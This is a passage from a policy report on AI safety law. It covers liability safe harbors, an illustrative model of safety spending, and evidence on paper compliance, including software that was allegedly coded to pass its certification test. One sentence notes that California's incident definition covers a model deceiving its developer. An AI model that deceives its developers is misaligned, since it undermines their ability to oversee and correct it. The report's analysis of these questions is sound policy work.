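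SB 315 would probably not have required that report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths, injuries and other harm from catastrophic risks, along with some cases where a model deceives its developer. A federal reporting system could collect more of the near misses that state law leaves out. After the visa incident, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

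### Whether developers follow the frameworks they publish

The evidence on compliance is thin, and much of it measures disclosure. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight promises from 2023. The average score was just over half. On the promise to secure their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), 11 companies scored zero. Some of these may have had good security that they kept secret, so the study does not prove that they broke the promise, but it does show that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its promises.

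Late publication is easier to observe. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card, a short report on the model and its tests, about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental. SB 315 would leave less room for such a delay because it requires a company to publish a report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others.

An early dispute under California's law was about how to read a company's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and it described the framework's wording as ambiguous. A developer accused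 of breaking its own rule can therefore benefit from having written the rule ambiguously.

Companies can also change a commitment before they break it. *Time* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a central promise from its safety policy not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Someone who later checked the company against the new policy would find no violation of the old promise. SB 315 would at least require the company to publish such a change and justify it.

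The Illinois audits should provide better evidence, because auditors will have access to unredacted documents and must describe material deviations from the law's requirements. Developers will have to publish each audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

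## What a liability shield does to spending on safety: a model with numbers

A law like SB 3444 changes how much harm a developer expects to pay for, which may change how much it spends on safety. Economists have modeled this kind of choice since the early 1970s (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*). The small model below uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate why a shield for paperwork and a shield for verified safety measures can have opposite effects.

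### What the firm spends without a shield

Suppose a firm runs an agent that might cause one serious accident a year, and the accident would do $10 million of harm (H). If the firm spends nothing on safety, the yearly chance of an accident is 10% (p0). If it spends s dollars a year on measures that work, the chance falls to

`p(s) = p0 · exp(−s/a)`

where a is $100,000. The first $100,000 cuts the chance from 10% to 3.7%, and the second cuts it to 1.4%. Each further dollar therefore achieves less than the one before.

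The firm expects to pay only a share L of the harm, here 60%, because some victims never sue and others cannot prove their case. It chooses s to minimize its safety spending plus its expected payments to victims:

`s + L · p(s) · H`

It keeps spending as long as another dollar on safety saves it more than a dollar in expected payments. It stops where the two are equal:

`1 = (L · p0 · H / a) · exp(−s/a)`

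Solving for s gives

`s* = a · ln(p0 · L · H / a)`

or zero if the logarithm is negative. With these numbers, the expression in parentheses is 0.1 × 0.6 × $10,000,000 / $100,000 = 6. The natural logarithm of 6 is about 1.79, so the firm spends about $179,000. The chance of an accident is then 1.67% a year, which makes the expected harm about $167,000. The firm expects to pay 60% of that, or $100,000, so its total cost is about $279,000.

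A firm that had to pay for all the harm would spend a · ln(10), or about $230,000, on safety, and the expected harm would be $100,000. That spending is also best for society in this model, because the firm bears every cost of its choice.

### A shield for paperwork alone

Suppose a law removes 90% of the liability of any firm that publishes a safety document. L falls from 0.6 to 0.06, and the expression in parentheses falls from 6 to 0.6. The logarithm of 0.6 is negative, so the firm spends nothing, because its first dollar of safety spending would save it only 60 cents.

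The chance of an accident returns to 10% and the expected harm rises to $1 million, six times what it was. The firm's own expected cost falls from $279,000 to $60,000. The firm would therefore pay up to $219,000 a year for the paperwork, more than it used to spend on safety.

Weaker shields do less damage. As long as the firm spends anything on safety, the expected harm equals a/L, so a shield that halves its liability doubles the expected harm, to $333,000. The firm stops spending on safety when the shield removes about 83% of its original liability.

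Similar shields already exist. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec describes many areas of US law, including environmental and employment law, that reduce or remove liability for organizations with "effective" internal compliance structures, and warns that this may provide too little deterrence. SB 3444 was close to the model's paperwork shield, but its conditions were somewhat stricter.

### A shield for verified spending

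The result changes if the law removes all liability, but only for firms that verifiably spend $230,000 on measures that work. The firm compares that amount, plus the cost of the paperwork, with the $279,000 it would otherwise face. It meets the condition if the paperwork costs less than about $49,000.

| Per year, before paperwork | No shield | 90% shield for paperwork | Full shield for verified spending |
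|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $179,000 | $0 | $230,000 |
| Expected harm | $167,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Harm the firm expects to pay for | $100,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Harm left with victims | $67,000 | $940,000 | $100,000 |
| Firm's total cost | $279,000 | $60,000 | $230,000 |

The verified shield cuts expected harm by 40% compared with no shield, but victims lose their compensation, so the losses they bear rise from $67,000 to $100,000. A legislator could prevent that rise by leaving the firm liable for a third of the harm. The firm would still accept the shield if the paperwork cost less than about $16,000.

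Paperwork and checking also cost money. The verified shield reduces expected harm by $67,000 but raises safety spending by $51,000, a net gain of about $16,000. If paperwork costs $30,000, the firm still accepts the shield, but society spends more than it saves.

Even without any paperwork, the shield reduces harm only if the law requires the firm to spend between $179,000 and $279,000 on safety. If the law required only $100,000, the firm would cut its spending to that amount and expected harm would rise to $368,000. If it required more than $279,000, the firm would decline the shield and go back to spending $179,000.

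Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, find a similar pattern for a different reward. They consider who should decide whether a customer's agent may operate the customer's account on a platform. JPMorgan Chase currently makes that decision itself, by blocking outside agents. Under their proposal, a platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent's expected risk was below a certified threshold. A developer whose agent starts with risk ρ0 has to invest at least

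`(ρ0 / threshold − 1) / ρ1`

where ρ1 measures how effectively investment reduces risk. A developer that would otherwise invest less stops exactly at that minimum, just as the firm stops at $230,000.

Their numbers are also illustrative. With ρ0 = 0.15 and ρ1 = 2, the best threshold is 0.0305, which requires an investment of 1.96 in the model's units. Without certification, the developer invests about 1.0 if the platform controls access and 1.1 if the user does. Certification beats both arrangements only for thresholds between 0.022 and 0.047, because a looser threshold does little to reduce risk and a stricter one costs too much to meet. Developers may not choose to meet even the best threshold without extra support, such as subsidies.

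Zhang and Xu propose access as the reward and would keep developers responsible for unsafe automation under their control. That is a major advantage over immunity. In the $10 million example, a firm that spends $230,000 and remains liable pays $290,000 in total, only about $11,000 more than it would without any scheme. If paperwork cost nothing, the firm would comply in return for a benefit worth slightly more than that, such as access to a bank's customers. Victims would bear $40,000 of the expected harm, compared with $100,000 under the full shield.

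### When firms differ in how much harm they can do

The $230,000 requirement suits a firm whose accident would cost $10 million, but a legislator usually has to set one rule for many firms. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) analyzes this problem. Regulators do not know how dangerous each firm is, so a uniform standard is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Firms know their own risks better, but liability gives them too little incentive to take care if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages. Shavell finds that combining regulation and liability is generally best, unless liability is so weak that it adds nothing to regulation or so complete that regulation is unnecessary.

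Shavell's numerical example uses the same exponential curve as the model here. Accidents cost between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best uniform standard without liability is $86.12 of care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard alongside liability is $70, because liability makes nearly all firms take more care than the standard requires. If firms have $60,000 and victims sue half the time, liability is too weak to have that effect, and the best standard is $86.12 again.

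A full safe harbor removes the incentive to do more than the standard requires. Shavell notes that, as a general legal principle, meeting a regulatory standard does not make a firm immune from liability. Suppose an accident at a second firm would cost $50 million. Without a safe harbor, the firm spends a · ln(30), or about $340,000, on safety, and the expected harm is $167,000. With one, it can cut its spending to $230,000, which triples the expected harm to $500,000.

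The least dangerous firms, those whose accidents would cost less than about $6.1 million, would not apply, because paying for the expected harm is cheaper than spending the required $230,000. Firms whose accidents would cost more than about $16.7 million were already spending more than the requirement, and the safe harbor leads them to spend less. It reduces harm only for firms between those figures, even if the paperwork is free and the checker makes no mistakes. In frontier AI, the possible harm varies enormously and nobody can estimate it well, so many developers are likely to fall outside the range where a single fixed requirement helps.

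### A checker that makes mistakes

A firm might also claim the shield without spending the required $230,000. Suppose a checker passes a share q of the firms that have not complied. A firm that fakes compliance gets the full shield if it passes and keeps its usual 60% liability if the checker catches it. It chooses its spending before it knows the result, so its expected liability is 0.6 × (1 − q).

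Putting that share into the earlier formula gives the faker's spending:

`a · ln(6(1 − q))`

The faker also expects to pay victims $100,000, because a firm that spends the cost-minimizing amount always has expected payments equal to a, unless that amount is zero. Honest compliance costs a · ln(10). If the paperwork costs both firms the same, faking and complying are equally attractive when

`ln(6(1 − q)) + 1 = ln(10)`

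or, rearranged, when 6(1 − q) = 10/e, which is about 3.68. That makes q about 0.39. Faking therefore pays once the checker passes more than about 39% of non-compliers.

At that point a faker spends about $130,000 on safety and its expected harm is about $272,000, compared with $167,000 with no shield. A shield with a poor checker can therefore do more harm than no shield. Experiments with real auditors, discussed later, give some idea of how often checkers pass firms they should fail.

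Penalties for faking compliance, which SB 3444 did not include, help a good deal. If the law doubles a caught faker's liability, the 6 in the formula becomes 12, and faking pays only if the checker passes more than about 69% of non-compliers.

Wrongly rejecting honest firms has the opposite effect. If the checker fails 10% of firms that really spent $230,000, those firms face their usual liability, which raises the average cost of honest compliance by about $6,000. Without a penalty for faking, the 39% figure falls to about 35%. Zhang and Xu recommend an appeal process for agents that a certifier wrongly rejects, and monitoring and suspension for those it wrongly approves.

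A traditional recommendation is to divide the usual penalty by the chance of catching an offender. If the checker catches one faker in four, liability would be four times the usual amount. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that this multiplier is right only in special cases and is often too large, because offenders who behave better may also reduce their chance of punishment. In this model, a faker's spending does not affect the chance of getting caught. A multiplier of four would make fakers spend $179,000, as they would with no shield, but a multiplier of about 2.5 is enough to make honest compliance cheaper than faking.

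### The best argument for a safe harbor

So far the firm's share of the harm has been the same however careful it was. In a negligence case, that share depends on whether a court thinks the firm took reasonable care, and the firm may not know in advance what the court will count as reasonable. Calfee and Craswell show that this uncertainty can make firms spend too little or too much on safety.

Suppose the firm already spends the ideal $230,000 and expects a court to find it negligent after 60% of accidents. Another $1,000 of safety spending would reduce expected harm by about $1,000, which saves the firm about $600. If the extra care also lowers the chance of a negligence finding by half a percentage point, the firm saves another 0.5% of the $100,000 expected harm, or $500. The total saving of about $1,100 exceeds the $1,000 spent, so the firm spends more than the ideal amount. If the chance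 falls by only 0.2 points, the total saving is about $800 and the firm spends too little.

Calfee and Craswell prove that these effects do not necessarily cancel out. Firms can overspend or underspend on safety even when courts' errors, whether too strict or too lenient, are perfectly balanced around the right standard. They also show that a firm that knows the standard, and knows it is set at the right level, complies with it exactly.

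This is the strongest economic argument for safe harbors. The retailer from earlier sections might not know whether "reasonable care" requires an employee to read every outgoing email. If a rule protected the retailer for capping refunds in software and reviewing emails with attachments, its engineers would know what to build. The retailer could also spend less on lawyers or on reviews that prevent almost nothing.

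But the argument requires somebody to know the right standard. In the model, a clear rule set at $100,000 would remove the uncertainty but raise the expected harm. Calfee and Craswell also describe remedies that keep liability in place, such as changing the damages or shifting the standard that courts apply. For example, lawmakers could publish detailed guidance on reasonable care without giving immunity to everyone who follows it.

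### Effort moves to what the checker measures

In the verified-shield case, the checker could tell useful safety spending from useless spending. In practice, a checker can often measure only some of the work. It can count test reports or try to issue a $201 refund, but judging whether engineers report near misses or look for unfamiliar failures is much harder.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that when people divide their attention among several tasks, stronger rewards for one task draw effort away from the others. In their examples, teachers paid by test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and factory workers paid per item may neglect quality or abuse shared machines. The harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured ones should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no performance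 pay.

Suppose the firm in the model spends $230,000 on measures that satisfy the checker, but only half of that, $115,000, reduces risk. The expected harm is then about $316,000, nearly double the figure with no shield. Because the shield is complete, the firm has no financial reason to choose more effective measures. The shield reduces harm only if at least 78% of the required spending is effective, the share needed to match the $179,000 the firm would have spent without a shield.

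The negligence rule has a weaker version of the same problem. As Shavell's 2005 survey explains, courts cannot include a precaution in the standard of care if they cannot observe it, so a firm can skip that precaution and still avoid liability. Under strict liability, the firm has a reason to take every useful precaution, including those nobody else can see.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's results suggest two ways to reduce the distortion. When much of the important safety work is hard to measure, a law could offer only a partial shield, so that the firm still has some reason to care about outcomes. The firm could also give easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. An engineer on a fixed salary whose only job is to look for unfamiliar failures does not have to choose between that work and producing reports for the checker.

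### What the model leaves out

After an accident, a firm may lose customers as well as pay damages. Suppose it would lose $2 million of business, whatever the courts decide. Without a shield, it would then spend about $208,000 on safety, and the expected harm would be $125,000. With the 90% paperwork shield, it would spend about $96,000 to protect its business, rather than nothing, but the expected harm would still rise to about $385,000.

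In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models such pressures when one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. Accidents damage those firms' reputations or expose them to regulatory penalties. Although the supplier owes victims nothing, it still invests in safety because its customers will pay more for a safer model. It may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. The analysis covers routine errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophes.

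Results like these can depend on fairly technical assumptions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) proves that, in its model, a weak minimum standard can leave AI less safe than no standard. Tsoy does not find this effect in a model that represents competition and bargaining more explicitly. The dollar figures here also depend on the illustration's assumptions, especially the curve that links spending to risk.

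Insurance can weaken or restore a firm's incentives. If the firm pays a fixed premium for full coverage, it no longer gains from preventing accidents and spends nothing on safety. If the insurer can observe the spending and adjusts the premium to match the risk, the firm spends $179,000 again. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers could improve safety most for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, but that frontier AI would need a carefully designed insurance mandate. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which could benefit from the proposal. A liability shield could also undermine insurers' oversight, because a firm that owes victims nothing has no reason to buy liability insurance.

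Trout lists other pressures that could push spending below the model's figures, including a race for market share, overconfident founders and the expectation of a government bailout. The model also ignores the cost of running courts and regulators. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation on that factor and three others: who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay and whether victims will sue.

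The results depend on how much the firm can pay. In Shavell's 1983 model, a firm never pays more than its assets. If the firm in the example owns only $6 million, and so pays for only 60% of the harm, doubling the penalty for faking has no effect, and faking is still profitable once the checker passes 39% of non-compliers.

If the firm owns only $1 million, it spends nothing on safety even without a shield. It also turns down the verified shield, because it would have to spend $230,000 to avoid expected payments of $100,000. Shavell finds that regulation alone works best when liability is this weak. If a small company's agent could do far more damage than the company is worth, lawmakers would have to require the safeguards directly, because immunity would be worth less to the company than the safeguards cost.

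## Paper compliance in organizations and regulated software

The firm in the model chose how much to spend on safety, and the money either reduced risk or did not. Real organizations often adopt a safeguard, announce it and then change their daily work very little. Sociologists call this decoupling, and it can happen without bad faith. A hospital can reassure regulators and patients as soon as it sets up a security program, but most of the cost comes later, when it trains staff and replaces old systems.

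*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) compares symbolic adoption to a house with an alarm sticker in the window but no alarm. Burglars avoid houses with such stickers, so the sticker may work until they learn that it is weak evidence of an alarm. A published ban on deleting records has even less effect on an agent that misreads a request, because the agent, unlike a burglar, isn't looking for an easier target.

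### How courts came to accept the form

The best-known research on this problem concerns employment discrimination in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left employers to work out much of what compliance required. Many wrote anti-harassment policies and set up procedures for grievances and staff evaluations.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, argue that these structures became symbols of compliance inside organizations and later in court. They call this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law regulates help determine what counts as obeying it. They tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures, inferring from their presence that the employer had not discriminated.

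Suppose a woman sues because her manager promotes only men, and the employer responds that it has a grievance procedure. A careful judge would ask how many complaints the procedure had upheld and what happened to the people who complained, while a deferential judge would treat the procedure's existence as evidence of fair treatment.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) report in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* that employers fare much better in court when judges defer in this way. Part of that association may run in the other direction, because a judge who has already decided for the employer on other grounds might cite the grievance procedure to strengthen the opinion.

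The US Supreme Court gave employers another reason to have such procedures in 1998, when it created an affirmative defense to some claims of harassment by a supervisor. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available. A written policy with a complaints procedure is the obvious evidence of reasonable care. But in one of the two cases that established the defense, the city of Boca Raton, Florida, lost despite having a policy, because it had never distributed it to its beach lifeguards. Courts can therefore check whether an employer put its policy into practice, but Edelman and colleagues' results suggest that for decades they did so less and less.

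### When a structure changes the workplace

An employer's win in court doesn't show that its policy failed at work, since employers with good policies should win more often. Edelman argues in *Working Law* that many of these symbolic structures do little to reduce discrimination. Albiston (2019), discussing the book in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, asks when they might be effective.

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly combined federal workforce data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of each employer's practices to see which practices raised the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers did the least. Mentoring and networking programs had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers made someone responsible for progress, for example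 by appointing a committee or a full-time staff member. These employers also got better results from training and mentoring.

Employers that put someone in charge may simply care more about the goal, and the makeup of management is only an indirect measure of discrimination. Still, the study suggests that the same training program can be largely symbolic at one company and useful at another, depending on whether anyone has the job of making it work. For the retailer, that would mean naming an employee who sees every refund the software rejects and has the authority to fix the tool.

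### Security technology in American hospitals

Angst and colleagues looked for a similar difference in hospital computer security. They followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and recorded 938 data breaches. They measured each hospital's investment in security by counting how many technologies it used from a list that included firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners.

The researchers expected hospitals with more of these security technologies to have fewer breaches, but found the reverse. They suggest that hospitals known for advanced security may attract hackers. Hospitals with better monitoring may also discover more of their breaches, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers checked whether breaches were prompting hospitals to buy more security, and their results barely changed.

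The researchers' main finding depends on dividing the hospitals into symbolic and substantive adopters. They inferred this division from breach histories, without visiting the hospitals to see whether staff followed the rules. They assumed that there were two hidden groups whose breach risk changed differently over time, and used a statistical model to estimate how likely each hospital was to belong to each group. They then found that hospitals in one group tended to be smaller, older, for-profit and religious, to belong to smaller hospital systems, and to have fewer uncommon technologies. They labeled this group symbolic because these traits mostly matched their predictions about symbolic adopters.

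In the symbolic group, breach risk rose faster over time at hospitals with more security technology. The substantive group showed no statistically reliable rise or fall. For hospitals with an average amount of security technology, the model's estimated yearly risk of a breach was 37.8 percentage points higher in the symbolic group by 2013.

That gap is surprisingly large given that only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals (about 2%) had a recorded breach in 2013. If the model's figure of 37.8% is roughly right, the symbolic group can't have included many more than 320 hospitals (121 divided by 0.378), about 5% of the total. The study may therefore describe a small set of hospitals with serious problems rather than a broad division between sincere and insincere ones.

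The way the researchers grouped the hospitals also weakens the conclusion. They used breach histories to separate them, so one group's worse record is partly a result of the sorting. The label "symbolic" is based on the hospitals' traits, which have other explanations. A small, old hospital may have outdated computers and little money even if its staff take security seriously. One of the seven predictions also failed, since teaching hospitals were more likely to belong to the substantive group.

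The researchers also counted a breach at a hospital system once for every member hospital, reasoning that most systems share patient records. One incident at a chain of 50 hospitals could therefore count as 50 breaches. For-profit hospitals had about 83 times the odds of belonging to the symbolic group, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6 to 1,000. This extreme result may partly reflect the counting method, since a few for-profit chains could have had a large influence on it.

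The study is stronger evidence for the simpler point that the number of safeguards is a poor measure of how well they work. A survey that counted the limits in companies' published agent policies would have the same weakness.

### Four attempts to reduce data breaches

If organizations can satisfy a security rule on paper, we would expect some rules to have no visible effect on breaches. In *What Work?*, Grindal (2021) examined four American interventions: a Massachusetts data security law, the federal HITECH Act on health records, the Federal Trade Commission's case against Wyndham Hotels, and cybersecurity rules from New York's financial regulator. All four used civil penalties to encourage organizations to create their own security programs.

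Grindal collected the breach reports that companies must file with state governments and tested whether the number changed after each intervention, allowing for the time each one took to come into force. Three of the interventions showed no effect. After New York's rules, there were about 27 fewer breaches in the following year.

Grindal suggests that differences in scope, content and penalties may explain why only New York's rules were followed by a fall. New York's rules apply to banks, insurers and other firms that need a license from the regulator, which therefore has unusual power over them. The rules also require a senior officer or the board to certify compliance every year, so a named person has to vouch for the program. But specific requirements can't be the whole explanation, because Massachusetts also required specific measures, such as encrypting personal data on laptops.

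With only four cases, nobody can tell which difference between them mattered. Testing four interventions also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to work by chance, and a fall in reported breaches could partly reflect changes in detection or reporting. Grindal does not expect the New York result to carry over to every setting. The three null results don't prove that companies complied only on paper, since attackers may have improved as quickly as defenses did.

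### Software written to pass its certification test

Software regulators can avoid some of these problems by testing the product itself. But a vendor that knows the test in advance can prepare for it without building what the test is meant to measure.

In 2009 Congress created payments for doctors and hospitals that used certified electronic health records. A doctor could receive up to $44,000 through Medicare or $63,750 through Medicaid, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, so vendors could hardly compete without certification. To be certified, a vendor had to attest that its software met the government's criteria and pass an independent body's test.

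One criterion required the software to handle standardized drug codes. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* (2017), the government alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its product, which was supposed to be able to retrieve any code from a complete database. The government also alleged that the software kept inaccurate logs of user actions, sometimes failed to check for dangerous drug interactions, and did not reliably record orders for scans.

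The company and three of its founders agreed to pay $154.92 million, and three other employees paid $80,000 between them. The settlement also covered claims that the company had paid customers to promote its product. The claims in the case were allegations, and no court found anyone liable. The case began when Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City agency, sued on the government's behalf. He received about $30 million.

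Ropes & Gray wrote that the allegations arguably read like "hyper-technical critiques" of a very complex program rather than a description of fraud. That is a reasonable view of some of them. An occasional failure to record a scan, for example, may be the kind of bug any large program has. But if the allegation about drug codes was true, somebody had to find out which codes the test used and write software for those alone, so the certificate gave doctors no information about the other codes. The case was about government payments, though, and doesn't establish how many patients the flaws harmed.

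A less predictable test would have made this much harder. If the complete database held 10,000 codes, a tester who picked one at random would have had a 99.8% chance of choosing one the vendor had not typed in. Tests of the refund agent could have the same weakness. If a certifier always tries to obtain a refund of $201, a developer can block that amount and still allow $3,000 refunds.

As part of the settlement, eClinicalWorks accepted five years of outside oversight. It had to hire an independent organization to assess its software quality controls and report to the government twice a year. It also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems and let them move their data to a competitor without charge. These conditions applied to the company's conduct after certification, which the original test did not cover.

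### Security reports with identical conclusions

Companies that sell software to other businesses, including many AI agent developers, often need a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes after examining the company's security controls. In a Type II report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over several months. Preparing for the audit can take hundreds of hours, and some startups sell software to speed it up.

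One of them is Delve, which two MIT dropouts founded in 2023 and which was later valued at $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of its clients accused it of mass-producing false evidence. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, analyzed reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. All 259 Type II reports had the same test procedures and conclusions, including a sentence with the same missing word. Some reports contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had filled in a description of its business.

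Shared findings are harder to explain innocently than shared wording. Every Type II report stated that the auditor could not test one control because the client had made no significant changes to key staff or their responsibilities during the period. If each client independently had only a 5% chance of such a change, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about one in 600,000. The reports also stated that none of these clients had lost a customer.

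DeepDelver also says that Delve's platform supplied policies, a risk assessment and minutes of board meetings that had not taken place, and that the client could accept each with a click. A public web page listed the client's security measures before the client had done any of the work. DeepDelver admits that the client knew some of the policies were false but adopted them because it had no time to rewrite them. By that account, the client was partly responsible, because it wanted the report more than the controls and the product made it easy to get the report without them.

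Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that Delve is an automation platform and does not issue compliance reports. Delve says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that clients can choose their own auditor. It also says that similar wording is normal because clients adopt standard sets of controls, and that its board minutes and policies are templates for clients to correct. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots.

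This defense is partly plausible. If the leaked documents were drafts, as Delve's chief executive said, auditors could have replaced the standard conclusions before signing. But the use of standard controls does not explain why the test results were also standard, and a draft that already contains the result makes it easy for an auditor to sign without checking. Settling the matter would require comparing the final reports with the auditors' own test records.

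Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Lovable, which makes an AI coding tool, and 11x, which sells AI sales agents, announced that they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* (2026). So did the dictation company Wispr Flow. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still described the accusations against Delve as allegations.

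The accounting profession has recognized the general problem. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which doesn't name Delve, reports that some accounting firms rely too heavily on outside platforms. Audits breach professional standards when they ignore each client's particular risks and so produce identical tests and reports. The AICPA, the profession's US body, now advises accountants who review other firms' work to compare several SOC 2 audits, often about five, when they see signs of trouble. Reviewers can't spot conclusions repeated across reports if they read only one.

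A SOC 2 report covers a company's own security controls. Even a sound one usually gives little evidence about whether the company's agent stays within its declared limits. A retailer that buys a refund agent from a company with a clean report still has to test whether the agent keeps to its $200 refund cap.

### Why the FDA asked for less paperwork and better testing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a different version of paper compliance, in which companies did the required work but directed too much of it at inspectors. Medical device makers must validate the software they use to run factories and manage quality, which means showing that it meets their needs. Many wrote step-by-step test scripts and saved screenshots even for functions that could hardly affect a patient. Testers could have spent that time looking for serious faults. The practice also discouraged manufacturers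 from installing newer automated systems, because each one would need another large set of documents.

In September 2025 the FDA finalized guidance on an alternative called computer software assurance, three years after publishing a draft. Under this approach, a manufacturer identifies each software function's purpose and asks whether its failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe. The answer determines how rigorously the manufacturer tests that function and how much it records.

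Suppose an insulin pump maker uses one program to reject pumps with leaking seals and another to track which employees have finished their training. The company should test the first program thoroughly, with planned cases and expected results. For the second, an experienced tester could spend an afternoon trying to make it fail and then write a short record of what happened. The FDA also recommends using the software's automatic logs instead of screenshots and paper copies.

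Manufacturers still keep records under the guidance, because an inspector needs to know who tested what and which problems they found. Manufacturers also judge their own risks, so a company could save money by classifying a dangerous function as harmless. The guidance is too recent for good evidence on whether devices have become safer.

The retailer could divide its testing the same way. It should try many ways of getting around the refund cap and the ban on deleting records, including unusual requests nobody wrote down in advance. It needs far less evidence that the agent greets customers politely.

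### Declaring changes to a medical AI device in advance

The FDA also lets manufacturers declare how a device will change after it goes on sale. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That is slow for AI software, which developers may want to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress authorized an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later.

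The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes each intended change, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assesses its benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan and each change passes its tests. Any other significant change needs the usual review, and releasing it without that review would break the law.

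A plan for software that marks possible tumors on lung scans might include entries like these. The figures are invented.

| Change | Condition | If the condition is not met |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model on scans from more hospitals | Finds at least 94% of 1,000 known tumors, with no more false alarms than the current version | The current version stays in use |
| Accept scans from another brand of scanner | Equally accurate on 500 scans from that brand | The software continues to reject those scans |
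| Recommend treatment as well as marking tumors | Outside the plan | The manufacturer must apply to the FDA |

A change control plan is a much more substantive declaration than the safety protocols in Illinois SB 3444. The FDA reviews the plan's tests before the manufacturer can rely on them, and a version that fails cannot go on sale. The Illinois bill would have let a developer choose its own tests without review and release a model that did badly on them.

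But the manufacturer still runs the tests and could repeat them until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a retrained version really finds only 93% of tumors. It has about a 12% chance of finding at least 940 of the 1,000 in the test by luck. If the manufacturer trains 20 such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is above 90%. A good plan would limit how many versions the manufacturer can try, or require fresh scans for a final test. It would also require monitoring in hospitals, where patients and equipment may differ from those in the test.

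A similar plan could help with the refund agent's payment tool, whose supplier added store credit three months after the retailer approved it. The retailer's contract could let the supplier fix bugs and improve speed if the tool still rejected every refund above $200 in a set of tests. Adding store credit would be outside the plan and require the retailer's approval, so the retailer could extend the cap to credit first. The retailer has no equivalent of the FDA to review the plan, so it would have to choose the tests itself and run some of them without telling the supplier which ones.

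## What safe harbors have done in practice

American regulators and legislators offered companies safe harbors long before AI agents existed, in fields including children's privacy, pollution and data security. Researchers have tested some of these safe harbors by measuring what the companies did. The best evidence of improvement comes from a pollution program that rewarded companies for reporting and fixing their own violations. Certificates for apps and websites were poor evidence of good conduct.

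| Regime | What a company must do | Who checks | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's privacy safe harbor | Join an approved private program and follow its guidelines | The program, under federal supervision | The program's own discipline usually replaces federal enforcement |
| TRUSTe privacy seal | Publish a privacy policy, describe its own practices and accept complaints | TRUSTe, largely from the company's answers | A seal to display |
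| EPA Audit Policy | Find, report and fix its own violations | Federal and state inspectors | Lower penalties or none |
| Ohio's cybersecurity defense | Write and follow a security program based on a recognized framework | Nobody before a breach, a court afterward | A defense to some lawsuits |

The TRUSTe seal shows what can happen when a certifier relies on what applicants declare about themselves. It isn't strictly a safe harbor, because it is a marketing tool and gives no legal protection.

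### Children's apps

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires websites and apps for children under 13 to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information. A company can join a safe harbor program that a private organization runs and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has approved. The FTC requires each program to have guidelines at least as protective as the federal rule and to assess its members independently. Members count as complying with the rule, and the FTC says that in most circumstances they face the program's own discipline instead of a formal federal investigation.

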